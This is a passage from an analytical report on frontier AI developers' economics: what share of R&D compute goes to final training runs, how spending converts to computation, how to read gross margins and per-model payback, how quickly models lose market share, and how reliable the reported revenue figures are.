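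The $5 billion figure for R&D compute depends on a guess about amortisation, which means spreading a cost over several years' accounts. Documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year, listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute that the company was amortising. Epoch assumed a period of two years and so doubled the $1 billion. With no amortisation, R&D compute would be $4 billion and final runs would be about 12% of it. With a period of three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion and final runs would be about 8% of it. The guess therefore makes little difference to the conclusion.

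The cost of the final runs is harder to pin down. Most of the $500 million seems to be for GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimated that training it took between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With the lowest value of each, the run cost $130 million:

40,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

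With the highest values for all three, the run would have cost about $1.19 billion. That combination is unlikely, but even then the run would have used less than a quarter of the year's R&D compute spending.

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for the two companies with Hong Kong prospectuses. They compared one year of R&D compute spending with the cost of training the models released in the year starting one quarter later, because developers pay for research some months before a release. Final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

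MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to 12.2% without them. Denain and Wu estimate that training one of these models, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. The 12.2% figure is too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final training runs but includes the research that led to them.

Epoch's publications also conflict with each other. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's R&D compute spending as $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while the breakdown of the three companies gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct and MiniMax spent as much in that quarter as it averaged in the other three, its share would be about 17%. Z.ai's figures are also odd, because they imply that its spending rose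 from $33 million in the second half of 2024 to $183 million in the next six months. That is possible, but it could also be a mistake about dates.

None of this threatens the main finding that most R&D compute at these three companies went to something other than final runs, but it does weaken any explanation of the differences between them. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments because it can read published work, learn from rumours or train on a leading model's answers. Such a company should put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for training. Z.ai does not clearly fit. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive, because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are so wide.

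These shares give a rough idea of how far off the reading of DeepSeek's number was. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending, the total behind V3 would have been between $25 million and $58 million, excluding salaries. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share in 2025 as OpenAI's did in 2024, they cost about $400 million across several models, or around 70 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million. Comparing Anthropic's entire $4.1 billion with the $5.6 million would instead give a ratio of more than 700.

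### From dollars to computation

Researchers who study AI progress usually care less about dollars than about the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. Denain and Wu use a formula that converts operations into dollars. Turned around, it reads:

operations = (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

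If a chip-hour costs $2, Anthropic's $4.1 billion buys 2.05 billion chip-hours (7.4 trillion chip-seconds), enough to run about 234,000 chips all year. If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about that of an H800) and runs at 35% utilisation, it performs 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The total is about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

The price and the utilisation are both guesses. The next table shows the result for other values, in units of 10²⁷ operations:

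| Price per chip-hour | 20% utilisation | 35% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| $2.00 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| $3.00 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The highest result is four times the lowest, although every value in the table is plausible and the spending is held constant. Anthropic's compute spending also grows roughly fourfold in a year, according to You, so an outsider who knew the company's exact R&D compute bill would still be uncertain about its amount of computation by as much as a year's growth.

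The left-hand column is probably closer to the truth. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation is at most 35%, and possibly as low as 15%, in the main stage of training on H800s. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, because it involves a lot of slow text generation. Their article gives 5% to 20% for this stage in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Experiments also tend to use chips inefficiently, because they fail, need debugging and leave machines idle between runs. Most R&D compute spending goes to work of this kind.

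For the same reason, final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If experiments reach half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that account for 10% of the spending perform about 18% of the operations.

The type of chip is another source of error. Downing describes Anthropic's contracts for both GPUs, which Nvidia makes, and TPUs, which Google designs. These differ in speed and price, and a newer chip may cost twice as much per hour but do three times the work. Changes in computation over time are somewhat safer to estimate than the amount in a single year, because an error that is the same every year cancels out. But the price of computation changes too. If spending rises fourfold while the price of an operation falls by 30%, the number of operations rises 5.7-fold. In the third quarter of 2026, however, expensive short-term contracts pushed Anthropic's costs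 up.

Computing capacity can sometimes be estimated without dollar figures. Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI's capacity from the total electric power of its data centres, which the company disclosed. This method avoids the uncertainty about rental prices but requires an assumption about how much power each chip needs. It also can't separate the computing used for research from the computing used to serve customers.

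### From spending to progress

Even an exact count of operations would measure only an input, and models can improve while that input shrinks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier, and it was the better model. OpenAI's total compute spending was growing about threefold a year at the time. Anyone who had only the accounts would have been right to expect a better model, but would also have expected a much larger training run.

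Spending can also rise quickly while progress stays steady or slows. Suppose Larch's model gains ten points on some test each time the company quadruples its computation. To gain ten points a year, Larch must quadruple its spending each year, from $700 million to $2.8 billion to $11.2 billion. If the next two quadruplings bring only seven points and then four, the accounts will look the same as if each had brought ten.

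Better algorithms cause the opposite error. Suppose Larch's researchers find a training method that gives the same result with a third of the computation. Larch can now get as much from $700 million as it used to get from $2.1 billion, but its R&D compute line doesn't change. If Larch also quadruples its computation that year, the effect is the same as using twelve times as much computation with the old method, but an outsider who saw only the spending would miss the factor of three.

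Competition may force a developer to keep raising its research budget just to hold its customers, even if each extra billion dollars brings less than the last. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter within twelve weeks, and that newer versions from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses. Rising R&D compute is therefore about as likely when research is getting harder as when it is going well, so it is weak evidence for either. Whether a model earns back its cost before rivals overtake it is a separate question that depends on margins.

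A fall in spending would be more informative. Developers have been increasing their budgets very fast, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If a leading developer with plenty of cash halved its R&D compute, it would probably have either stopped expecting much from larger experiments or found a way to need far less compute. These explanations have very different implications for progress.

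On the most favourable assumptions in the table, a training run of 10²⁸ operations would have cost Anthropic more than $10 billion. The company can't have paid for a run that large from its 2025 research budget unless its chips cost much less per operation than assumed here.

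## Do profit margins show whether models are becoming cheaper to run?

Once a model is on sale, its developer pays to produce every answer. A developer that finds a cheaper way to produce answers should have a higher gross margin if nothing else changes, so it is tempting to read the margin as a gauge of efficiency. But something else usually does change. Gross margin is one minus serving cost divided by revenue, and splitting those two amounts into their parts gives:

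gross margin = 1 − (unit cost ÷ price) × (1 + free use) ÷ capacity in use

Unit cost is the cost of producing a batch of answers on machines that are always busy. Free use is the number of batches the developer gives away for each one it sells. Capacity in use is the share of time the serving machines spend answering users, whether or not they pay.

Larch AI, the invented developer, sold a batch for $10 and spent $4 on serving for each batch sold. Suppose it also gave away one batch for every two it sold, and its machines were busy three quarters of the time. The unit cost was then only $2, and free users and idle machines accounted for the other $2. The table shows how Larch's margin responds to various changes:

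| Change | Price | Unit cost | Free use | Capacity in use | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 | $2 | 0.5 | 75% | 60% |
| Unit cost and price both halve | $5 | $1 | 0.5 | 75% | 60% |
| Only unit cost halves | $10 | $1 | 0.5 | 75% | 80% |
| Only price halves | $5 | $2 | 0.5 | 75% | 20% |
| Unit cost halves, free use quadruples | $10 | $1 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Free use ends | $10 | $2 | 0 | 75% | 73% |
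| Machines fill up | $10 | $2 | 0.5 | 100% | 70% |

When unit cost and price both halve, Larch's margin stays the same even though Larch has become twice as efficient. This is normal under competition, because rivals that learn the same technique can undercut Larch until customers get the whole saving. The margin also stays the same if Larch spends the saving on free users. In the last two rows, the margin rises by 10 points or more although the model is no cheaper to run.

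Free use greatly lowers OpenAI's gross margin. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a reported margin of 33% for 2025, which implies about $8.8 billion of inference spending on revenue of $13.1 billion. About $4.5 billion of that spending served paying users, and the margin would have been 66% if only they were counted. OpenAI could get much closer to 66% by restricting its free service, without any technical advance.

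The effect of idle capacity is harder to see. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's commitments are fixed while its customers can leave, so a fall in demand would reduce its margins. Which margin falls depends on how the developer uses the spare machines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a simplified example in February 2026. A developer buys $100 billion of compute, uses half to earn $150 billion from customers and half for research, and makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, researchers get the spare capacity. If customers need only $30 billion of the compute and bring in $90 billion, the profit becomes a loss of $10 billion, but the gross margin is still 67%, because the developer now counts the spare machines as a research cost.

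The average price customers pay can change even if the price list stays the same. According to the software engineer Sean Goedecke, paying by usage for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would cost programmers about ten times as much as doing the same work on a monthly subscription. If customers move from subscriptions to usage billing, the margin rises.

Published figures for Anthropic's margin differ widely. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. Given the revenue Anthropic later reported, that implies a serving cost of about $6.5 billion, more than its entire compute bill for the quarter. The estimate was either far too low or included large costs other than compute. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a figure nearly twice as high. Anthropic's breakdown of its compute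 bill also supports a higher margin. Compute for serving customers cost less than $3.0 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion, so the margin after compute costs alone was at least 81%. Subtracting the cloud marketplaces' share of sales would lower it.

### Margins next to prices

A margin is more useful when read alongside the price of a fixed level of performance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this price for each week between early 2024 and October 2026, using the models on sale. Their hedonic index tracks the price per token of a model whose capability, speed and other features stay constant. That price fell by 71% a year.

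Developers rarely cut the prices of models already on sale. Zhang and colleagues tracked the same versions from week to week and found that their prices fell by an average of 14% a year, but rose by about 11% when versions were weighted by use. Nearly all of the overall decline in prices came from new versions that offered more for the money.

Profit margins can show whether prices fell because costs fell or because developers accepted greater losses. Suppose a developer charges $10 for some level of performance at a margin of 40%, so its cost is $6. A year later, it charges $2.90 for the same performance. If the margin is still 40%, the cost has fallen to $1.74. Even if the margin has dropped to zero, the cost has more than halved, to $2.90. The cost could have stayed at $6 only if the margin had fallen to minus 107%.

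OpenAI's gross margin fell from about 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to figures Sevilla and colleagues cite. If its prices for equal performance fell as fast as the market's, its costs for that performance fell by about 68%, despite the lower margin. But OpenAI's prices may have fallen at a different rate, because the price index covers the whole market, including cheap Chinese models.

In *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, Ed Zitron argued in September 2025 that inference was becoming more expensive because reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. He is right that long workings can raise the price of an answer. If the price per token falls by 71% but an answer uses four times as many tokens, the price per answer rises by 16%. But the answer may be much better, and a customer satisfied with last year's quality can often get it from a smaller model. Zitron also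 saw no way for the companies to improve their margins, but Anthropic's results have since proved him wrong.

Anthropic's margin has risen sharply. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts it at minus 94% in 2024 and between 40% and 50% in 2025. Together with the 2026 figure, these margins imply that Anthropic spent $1.94 to serve each dollar of sales in 2024, 50 to 60 cents in 2025, and less than 19 cents in 2026. The figures come from different sources and may not count the same costs, but a tenfold fall is too large for differences in definition to explain alone.

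Lower running costs probably explain part of the rise in margins, though some of the savings come from better chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. He also emphasises revenue. In August 2026 he put the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. At that upper figure, the margin is 70% to 80%. He says a developer earns that much only while its models are clearly better than what others sell. A margin that rises for this reason is evidence of a lead over competitors, and the cost of producing an answer may not have changed.

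Outsiders can estimate the margin on some models without seeing the developer's accounts. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), other companies can run it and sell access. Zhang and colleagues treated the lowest price these companies charged as an approximation of serving cost and compared it with the developer's own price for 43 models. The median implied margin was 73% overall, 83% for Alibaba and 10% for DeepSeek. Each comparison involves a single model, so differences in pricing explain that gap more easily than differences in how efficiently models run. The method doesn't work for OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models, whose weights are secret.

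### What GPT-5 cost to run

The GPT-5 study by Sevilla and colleagues, which Epoch AI published with the newsletter Exponential View, is the most detailed public attempt to work out the economics of one generation of models. OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so the study covers everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. The estimates are:

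| GPT-5 period | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference | −4.3 |
| Gross profit | 1.8 |
| Staff, excluding research | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administration | −0.2 |
| Operating result before research | −0.1 |

The revenue estimate, an average of about $1.5 billion a month, is fairly well supported, since OpenAI took in just over $1 billion in July and about $1.7 billion in December. The staff cost estimate is much weaker. It relies on the assumption that 40% of pay and shares went to people who run models, based only on the fact that 40% of compute went to inference.

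Sevilla and colleagues then varied all the inputs together in a simulation. This gave a gross margin of about 30%, with a 90% range of 25% to 45%, and an operating margin before research of about -5%, with a range of -30% to 10%. They left out Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, thought to be about 20%, because it divides the proceeds between two companies and is not a cost of running a model. Including it would lower the operating margin to about -25%.

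Sevilla and colleagues used the 33% margin reported for the whole of 2025 to calculate the year's inference cost, then assigned the GPT-5 period a share in proportion to its revenue and added $200 million for servers and networking. Their result of 30% is therefore the company's annual margin with a small adjustment. It would have been the same if GPT-5 had cost half or twice as much to run as its predecessor, as long as the year's total inference cost was the same.

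When the study first appeared in January 2026, it estimated a gross margin of 48%. In March, after new information and comments from people familiar with OpenAI's finances, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs. A 48% margin on revenue of $6.1 billion implies inference costs of about $3.2 billion, so the revision raised them by roughly a third. Gross profit fell by nearly 40%, from $2.9 billion to $1.8 billion, and the margin fell to 30%. If a company's margin rose from 30% to 48% between two years, its serving cost per dollar of sales would have fallen by about a quarter. Here, correcting one estimate produced the same gap, for a product that had already been replaced.

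The revision also lowered the marketing estimate, which had included the cost of answering free users. This partly offset the higher inference cost, so the operating margin depends less than the gross margin on where the cost of free use appears in the accounts.

### Does each model pay for itself?

The heads of both companies have defended their losses by separating the finances of individual models from those of the company. In August 2025, Amodei asked John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, to imagine a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year. In that second year, the company spends $1 billion training another model, which brings in $2 billion in the third year while the company spends $10 billion on its successor. The company's annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million to $8 billion, even though each finished model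 brings in twice what it cost to train.

Amodei called the example cartoonish, and it ignores the cost of inference. When Collison suggested that models paid back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make any specific claim. Six months later, he gave Dwarkesh Patel a version that included inference, in which a model costs $1 billion to train, earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. The company meanwhile spends $10 billion on the model's successor, so it loses $7 billion that year.

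Sam Altman made a weaker claim. Willison (2025) quotes him as telling reporters that OpenAI was profitable on inference, and that "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company." Revenue can more than cover the cost of running the models even if no model ever earns back its development cost. In an interview reported by Search Engine Journal, Altman said that income from inference would eventually exceed the cost of training. Even his weaker claim looks optimistic compared with the GPT-5 estimates, in which OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for any research.

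Sevilla and colleagues tested the stronger claim. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025, including staff, data and R&D compute, with about $5 billion of it spent in the four months before GPT-5's launch. Gross profit from GPT-5's four months as the leading model was about $2 billion, far less than that $5 billion. At the same rate, repaying it would have taken about ten months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

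This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact margin. With January's 48% margin, gross profit would have been $2.9 billion, still well short of $5 billion. OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of more than 80% to break even in four months. Including GPT-5.2 doesn't change the conclusion either. By March 2026, the combined gross profit was about $4 billion, while Sevilla and colleagues estimate the combined research cost at more than $7 billion.

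The more serious problem is the $5 billion figure. As Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out earlier work on reasoning models that GPT-5 relied on but includes work that benefited GPT-5's successors. If 60% of the $5 billion paid for knowledge, data and tools for later models, GPT-5 cost only $2 billion to develop and roughly broke even. If nothing carried over, it lost $3 billion.

Zhang and colleagues compared the lifetime revenue of ten closed models with the estimated cost of their final training runs. Assuming a 60% gross margin, the median model earned back 2.6 times the cost of its final run, with a range of 0.1 to 28 times. A typical model therefore seems to repay its final run, but this is far from repaying the research. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, R&D compute in 2025 cost more than ten times as much as the final runs behind that year's models.

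They also treated R&D compute as an investment that loses value, quickly for the part spent on a particular version and slowly for the part that carries over to later ones. If the spending is split equally between the two, OpenAI's 2025 revenue fell about $1.8 billion short of covering inference and the lost value, and Anthropic's fell $0.8 billion short, before staff and other costs. Excluding the cost of free users turns OpenAI's shortfall into a $1.7 billion surplus. Both companies show a surplus if R&D compute loses value at the slower rate that US official statistics use for software.

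Anthropic's 2026 results support Amodei's argument much better. In the first half of the year, its revenue exceeded the cost of its serving compute by more than $13 billion. Subtracting all operating costs other than compute, including researchers' pay, leaves about $5.3 billion. Epoch AI roughly estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in all of 2025, so the models on sale covered that amount within six months. OpenAI had not done anything similar the previous autumn. The improvement came largely from revenue more than doubling between the first and second quarters, and it shows little about what it costs to produce an answer.

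Dwarkesh Patel objected that if a developer stopped training new models, it would make money for about two months, after which it would no longer have the best model. On that view, treating the next model as a separate investment is misleading, because a developer needs it to keep selling anything. The objection is stronger if customers leave older models quickly.

### How quickly models lose customers

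Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. Because a model's weights don't wear out, a version loses customers mainly when something else becomes more attractive. The rate of loss might therefore measure progress better than any profit margin.

They reconstructed weekly sales from archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings, covering 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They calculated each version's revenue from its usage and list prices. To measure capability, they combined many benchmarks into a single scale, on which one unit is the standard deviation among the models on sale. They followed each version from its fourth week, to give customers time to adopt it. A version counted as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it was released.

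To find out which products gained the share a version lost, Zhang and colleagues had to separate the version's own decline from improvements in the alternatives. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices had become neither better nor worse in buyers' eyes. If this group's share fell by 5% in a week, they inferred that the alternatives had improved enough to reduce any unchanged product's share by 5%. They then divided that loss among the products that gained share.

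Among 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer versions from rivals accounted for 84% of the average loss, and newer versions from the same developer for 14%. The same developer's portion rises to about a third if we assume that customers prefer to stay with one developer. A developer's own new release can have a strong effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although rivals also launched models in those weeks.

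Changes in the prices of older versions accounted for essentially none of the loss. That doesn't quite rule out price competition, because the study counts a new rival that is no better but costs half as much as a newer version, not as a price cut. But the study also estimates how strongly buyers respond to capability and to price. An advantage of one unit of capability, which is about a year's progress at the frontier, multiplies a version's share by about 15. Halving the price multiplies the share by only about 1.6, or by about 4 on the study's highest estimate of price sensitivity. The price of a fixed capability fell by 71% a year, but the average price that buyers paid per token fell by only 17%, because they took most of the gain as better models instead of cheaper ones.

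Zhang and colleagues link the loss to progress with a formula:

rate of share loss = sensitivity to capability × (1 − own share) × yearly growth in rivals' capability

With a sensitivity of 2.74, an average share of 1.6% and capability growth of 1.03 units a year, the predicted rate of loss is 2.78. On the logarithmic scale used here, that means a version keeps about 6% of its share after a year. The measured loss to other products was 2.56. Someone who didn't know how fast capability was growing could use the measured loss to solve the formula for growth, which gives 0.95 units a year, 8% below the figure from benchmarks.

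That match is impressive, but it does not measure progress independently, because the sensitivity of 2.74 comes from benchmark scores. Sensitivity also fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, so a version would have lost share about 20% more slowly even if models had kept improving at the same pace. In that case, an observer still using 3.19 would have wrongly reported that progress had slowed.

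How quickly frontier versions lose share also depends on what people use them for. They lost half their share in nine weeks among programmers but in about seven months among people using models for role-play, and in translation they lost none in the first year. These are largely the same models, competing with the same rivals. If programming became a larger part of OpenRouter's traffic, the overall rate of loss would rise even if the pace of research stayed the same. A leading version also loses share when rivals catch up with it, even if the frontier does not advance.

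Even so, the rate at which models lose share is a more direct measure of progress in capability than gross margin is, because improvements in competing models are its main cause. But readers of financial disclosures need sales for each version to calculate it, and company totals can hide the loss completely. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version in the group of 28 lost about nine tenths of its share while its dollar revenue fell by only 8%.

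## How far can the reported figures be trusted?

Before any accounts appeared, outsiders relied on leaks, estimates and the companies' own announcements. They can now check several of those early figures:

| Figure | First reported | Audited or filed later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $13.07 billion | rounding |
| Anthropic's revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.731 billion | 1.5% too high |
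| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.956 billion | 0.9% too low |
| Anthropic's adjusted margin, third quarter of 2026 | 11% | 15% | 4 points too low |
| Anthropic's loss, 2025 | $5.2 billion | ≈ $8.07 billion | different measures |

The revenue figures are largely accurate. OpenAI's audited total, which Cape Fear Advisors summarises, matches the press figure. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) gives Anthropic's first-quarter revenue as $4.8 billion, but the correct figure is $4.731 billion, which rounds to $4.7 billion. This 1.5% error doesn't change any conclusion about growth, because Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter.

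The leaked margin of 11%, which Mowshowitz took from Bloomberg, is harder to explain. Excluding only stock-based pay gives about 3%, excluding only the non-cash donations gives about 8%, and excluding both, as Anthropic does, gives 15%.

The two figures for Anthropic's 2025 loss measure different things. The first, from December 2025, was a projected loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The second is the operating loss. The draft prospectus showed operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), and subtracting revenue of $4.585 billion leaves a loss of $8.07 billion. The change of measure probably doesn't account for the whole $2.9 billion gap, because Anthropic rented most of its computers and so had little depreciation to leave out. The projection may also have left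 out stock-based pay, but that was only $286 million in the first half of 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The company had presumably underestimated its costs as well.

Most of the gap comes from costs other than compute. The projection left about $2.9 billion for staff and other costs, but the actual amount was $5.3 billion. This lowers the R&D compute share in Epoch AI's breakdown from 42% to about 32%.

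Some reported figures still can't be checked. An early report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, while the October prospectus gives a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) sensibly doesn't call the prospectus figure a correction, because the two figures may cover different agreements. The prospectus figure has also changed, from $111.1 billion in the leaked draft to $121.3 billion in the November amendment, and each version could have been right on its date.

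### Counting cloud sales

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their services through cloud providers, which keep a cut. Anthropic counts everything the customer paid as revenue and lists the cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, which keeps $15, and the developer spends $20 on compute to answer the requests:

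| | Counted in full | Developer's share only |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $85 |
| Compute | −$20 | −$20 |
| Gross profit | $80 | $65 |
| Provider's cut | −$15 | – |
| Left over | $65 | $65 |
| Gross margin | 80% | 76% |
| Margin after the cut | 65% | 76% |

The developer keeps $65 either way. Counting the sale in full raises revenue and the gross margin, because Anthropic, as Patience notes, lists the cut under sales and marketing rather than as a direct cost. But it lowers the margin after subtracting the cut.

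The $15 is probably close to Anthropic's average. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that the company's revenue would be 6% to 10% lower if it counted only its own share. Nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the providers must keep between 12% and 20% of those sales. If the providers' cuts were also 6% to 10% of total revenue in the first half of 2026, treating them as a direct cost would lower Anthropic's margin after compute costs from at least 81% to between 71% and 75%.

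OpenAI, by contrast, receives roughly 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend on its models through Microsoft, Patience writes. It would therefore report about $20 of revenue from a $100 sale. Under Anthropic's method, it would report $100 of revenue and about $80 of cost.

US accounting rules allow both treatments, depending on whether the developer or the cloud provider controls the service before the customer gets it. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business could reach different conclusions. Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been between $15.3 billion and $15.9 billion, and its lead over OpenAI would have been 53% to 59% instead of 70%. The difference in accounting therefore explains only a small part of the lead.

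Anthropic's method is better for judging how useful the models are, because it tracks what customers pay. If a company switched from buying directly from OpenAI to buying the same service through Microsoft, OpenAI's revenue from that company could fall by four fifths even though the company used the models just as much.

### Run-rates, free users and adjusted profit

Although no outsider has to check run-rate figures, Anthropic's pass a simple test. Multiplying a quarter's recognised revenue by four gives the average annual rate during that quarter, which should lie close to any run-rate announced around the middle of it:

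| 2026 | Recognised revenue × 4 | Run-rates reported for the same quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $18.9 billion | $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March |
| Second quarter | $46.2 billion | $30 billion in April, $47 billion in late May |
| Third quarter | $67.8 billion | $65 billion at the end of July |

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, multiplied by four, also fits the run-rate of just over $40 billion reported in August. This check is rough because, as You and Bye (2026) warn in *An update on AI’s most important number*, the dates and amounts in such reports are too uncertain for exact calculations. But a company that annualised signed orders, or its single best week, would probably have reported a run-rate too high to fit its quarterly revenue.

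Run-rates and recognised revenue can also give different growth rates. Anthropic's run-rate rose ninefold during 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion, while its recognised revenue rose twelvefold from 2024 to 2025, from $386 million to $4.585 billion. The revenue increase compares totals for two full years, so it also reflects growth during 2024.

A developer can book the cost of answering free users either as a cost of providing the service or, since free users may later pay, as marketing. Booking it as marketing would have doubled OpenAI's gross margin for 2025, to about 66%, without changing its operating loss. Two developers' gross margins are therefore hardly comparable unless both disclose which method they use.

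Anthropic left $2.2 billion of stock-based pay out of its adjusted profit for the first half of 2026. This was the main cost it excluded, and it came to more than $400,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees in six months. Companies exclude this pay because it uses no cash, but shareholders still bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. The exclusion also hides part of the cost of research. If Larch AI, the invented developer, paid its researchers $50 million in shares instead of cash, its adjusted profit would rise by $50 million without any change in its staff or their work.

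### Revenue from investors, large customers and rule-breakers

Revenue can be correctly recorded and still be poor evidence that customers find the models useful. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into an AI developer and then buys $100 million of answers from its models. The developer's revenue rises by $100 million, all from its own investor. The sale is as informative as any other if the investor wanted the answers and would have bought them from a company it had no stake in. But if the investor was trying to raise the value of its shares by making the developer's growth look better, the sale is almost no evidence that the models are useful.

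OpenAI received about 9% of its 2025 revenue from two of its investors. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the Japanese investment company SoftBank paid $867 million and Microsoft paid $303 million. A reader who distrusts this revenue and excludes all of it would still count $11.9 billion.

Anthropic's relationships are more complicated. According to Zinner, Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in it, sell it compute, resell its models and buy access to them for their own use. PitchBook said Anthropic's largest sources of revenue were Amazon and Google, but much of that money presumably comes from other companies that buy through their marketplaces. Anthropic counts those buyers as its own customers, and no single customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If Anthropic applied that definition of a customer consistently, none of the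 three cloud providers spent more than about $3.3 billion on Anthropic's models for its own use in that period.

Anthropic can earn some revenue from Amazon without receiving new cash. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. According to Zinner, when the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If Amazon owed $1 billion for models, it could cancel $1 billion of the loans instead of paying. Anthropic would have earned that revenue, but it would have received the cash years earlier, as an investment.

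Most of the money that moves between Anthropic and its suppliers goes to the suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026, while Anthropic owes Google's cloud business more than ten times that. Supplier finance therefore probably inflates a developer's compute commitments more than its revenue, because it makes large contracts easier to sign.

Anthropic's revenue is also a weaker guide to AI progress because much of it depends on the decisions of a few customers. The five largest provided about 25% of revenue, or some $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, and Almazora reports that many of the largest clients have no long-term contract. If a customer that provided just under 10% of revenue moved to a rival, Anthropic's revenue would fall by about that share even if its models hadn't changed. That drop would be small beside quarterly growth of 47%, but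 it would matter in a slow year.

The dependence on a few large customers is shrinking. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which implies that the top five's share fell from about 29% in the first half to 21%. Sales outside the top five were about $13.4 billion that quarter, compared with about $11.5 billion in the whole first half.

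Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue for the nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that these customers broke either usage policies or commercial terms, and that stricter enforcement could slow growth. They presumably paid because the models were useful to them, so their purchases are some evidence of capability. But Anthropic could lose this revenue by deciding to cut them off. The estimate also includes only the customers that Anthropic caught.

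These doubtful categories may overlap, so they can't simply be added up. One of the five largest customers might also be an investor, and a large customer might also have broken the rules.

### Legal liability and incentives

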